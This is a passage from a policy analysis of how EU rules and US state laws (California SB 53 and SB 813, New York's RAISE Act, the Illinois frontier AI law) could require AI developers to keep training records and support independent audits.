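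A separate audit law is the best alternative. Auditors need rules on independence, competence and payment, which would be out of place in a template for copyright holders. But an auditor who arrives in 2028 cannot examine logs that the company deleted in 2027. So it seems sensible for documentation rules to specify what developers must keep, and for audit rules to specify who may examine it. On this view, the fourth premise is true of a duty to keep records, partly true of a duty to show them, and false of a duty to publish them.

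### Routes in the European Union

The EU could add some of this without a new act of Parliament and the Council.

| Route | Who decides | What it could add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the summary template | The Commission | The amount of data from each kind of source | It must remain a summary |
| Revision of the Code of Practice | The drafters and the Commission, then each signatory | A commitment to keep logs, manifests and old graders | Voluntary |
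| Delegated act under Article 53(6) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | New items in Annex XI, such as a hash of the data manifest | It must reflect technological developments |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A common format for training records | Voluntary, and slow to write |

The European Commission has said it will monitor the template and review it where necessary, based on practical experience and changes in technology and the market. It has not set a date for a review. Asking for the amount of data from each kind of source would be the easiest improvement to defend, because it would help rightsholders as well as auditors.

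Revising the Code's Safety and Security chapter is probably the quickest way to get better records. Signatories already have to keep descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures for ten years, so the drafters could add training records to that list. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates only in very rare cases. A review two years after the Code's publication would fall in July 2027. The new commitment would bind only the companies that accepted it, and Google already has reservations about trade secrets.

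A change to the Code could also affect the United States. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat certain developers as meeting one of its requirements if they agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

A delegated act lets the Commission amend or supplement the less essential parts of a law. It would apply to providers that refuse to sign the Code, such as Meta. Article 53(6) probably does not let the Commission create a separate duty to keep records, since it covers only the annexes, which list information. But if Annex XI listed a hash of the data manifest, every provider that has to write technical documentation would need to make a manifest. The Commission would have to argue that technology had advanced, and its best evidence is probably methods of replaying training that need less compute.

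The Commission may have more pressing uses for its powers over documentation. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into general-purpose models in October. In closing it, she encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data, but no such official is pressing for training records.

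Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the obligations it covers, but following the Code does not create this presumption. However, late standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so a standard on training records could take years.

### Audit laws in the United States

The California Legislature would have to amend SB 53 to make developers keep training logs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology that concern only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could suggest covering more companies, but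 its task does not include recommending that they keep training logs.

California dropped the audit clause from SB 53 and has since begun to regulate auditors instead. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. The first requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The second creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits the bill covers (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

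SB 813 expressly does not require developers to undergo audits, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. Both laws define a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California does not require process integrity, so an audit of a training process would fall mostly outside this definition, unless the developer had promised relevant controls in its SB 53 framework. However, the agency must convene working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could specify which training records an auditor should expect to find.

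SB 813 may also create some demand for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. BSA objects that this will push companies to buy audits defensively. It also objects that the law sets no minimum experience for designated auditors and does not require recognised accreditation. The second criticism is fair, since a poor audit could reassure people about a model that someone had tampered with.

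OpenAI is a member of BSA but supported both bills, and it asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua. The accounting firm EY, which could sell AI audits, is also a member, though membership doesn't show that it shares BSA's view. Apollo Research has argued for more outside access to training, which would probably bring it more work.

According to CalMatters, an earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit. The weaker final version bans this only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans other relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

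California lawmakers have also considered a copyright bill, AB 412. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) described it in June, the bill would make developers document the copyrighted material they train on and help rightsholders find out whether a model was trained on their work. An auditor could start from this list, but would also need the rest of the data, the code and the graders.

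New York came close to requiring audits. Its frontier model law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, originally required developers to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* still listed an annual independent audit among the act's requirements. But Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law and does not require audits.

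New York's final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might be able to use this power to specify what records developers must keep, which would be faster than passing another law.

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

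The audit covers compliance with the law's framework and transparency rules, which are almost the same as SB 53's. Whether an auditor examines any training logs will therefore depend on what the developer has promised in its framework.

The auditor must describe the method and the kinds of information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the audit examined any training records. However, the developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, and the state receives the redacted version. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but the law's audit provisions do not require it to keep any logs, including those the auditor relied on.

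More laws of this kind may follow. Virginia has ordered a study on licensing AI auditors, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois could also fill the gap in its own law. From 2029, its emergency management agency will report to lawmakers every year and may recommend changes to any part of the act, such as adding a duty to keep training records.
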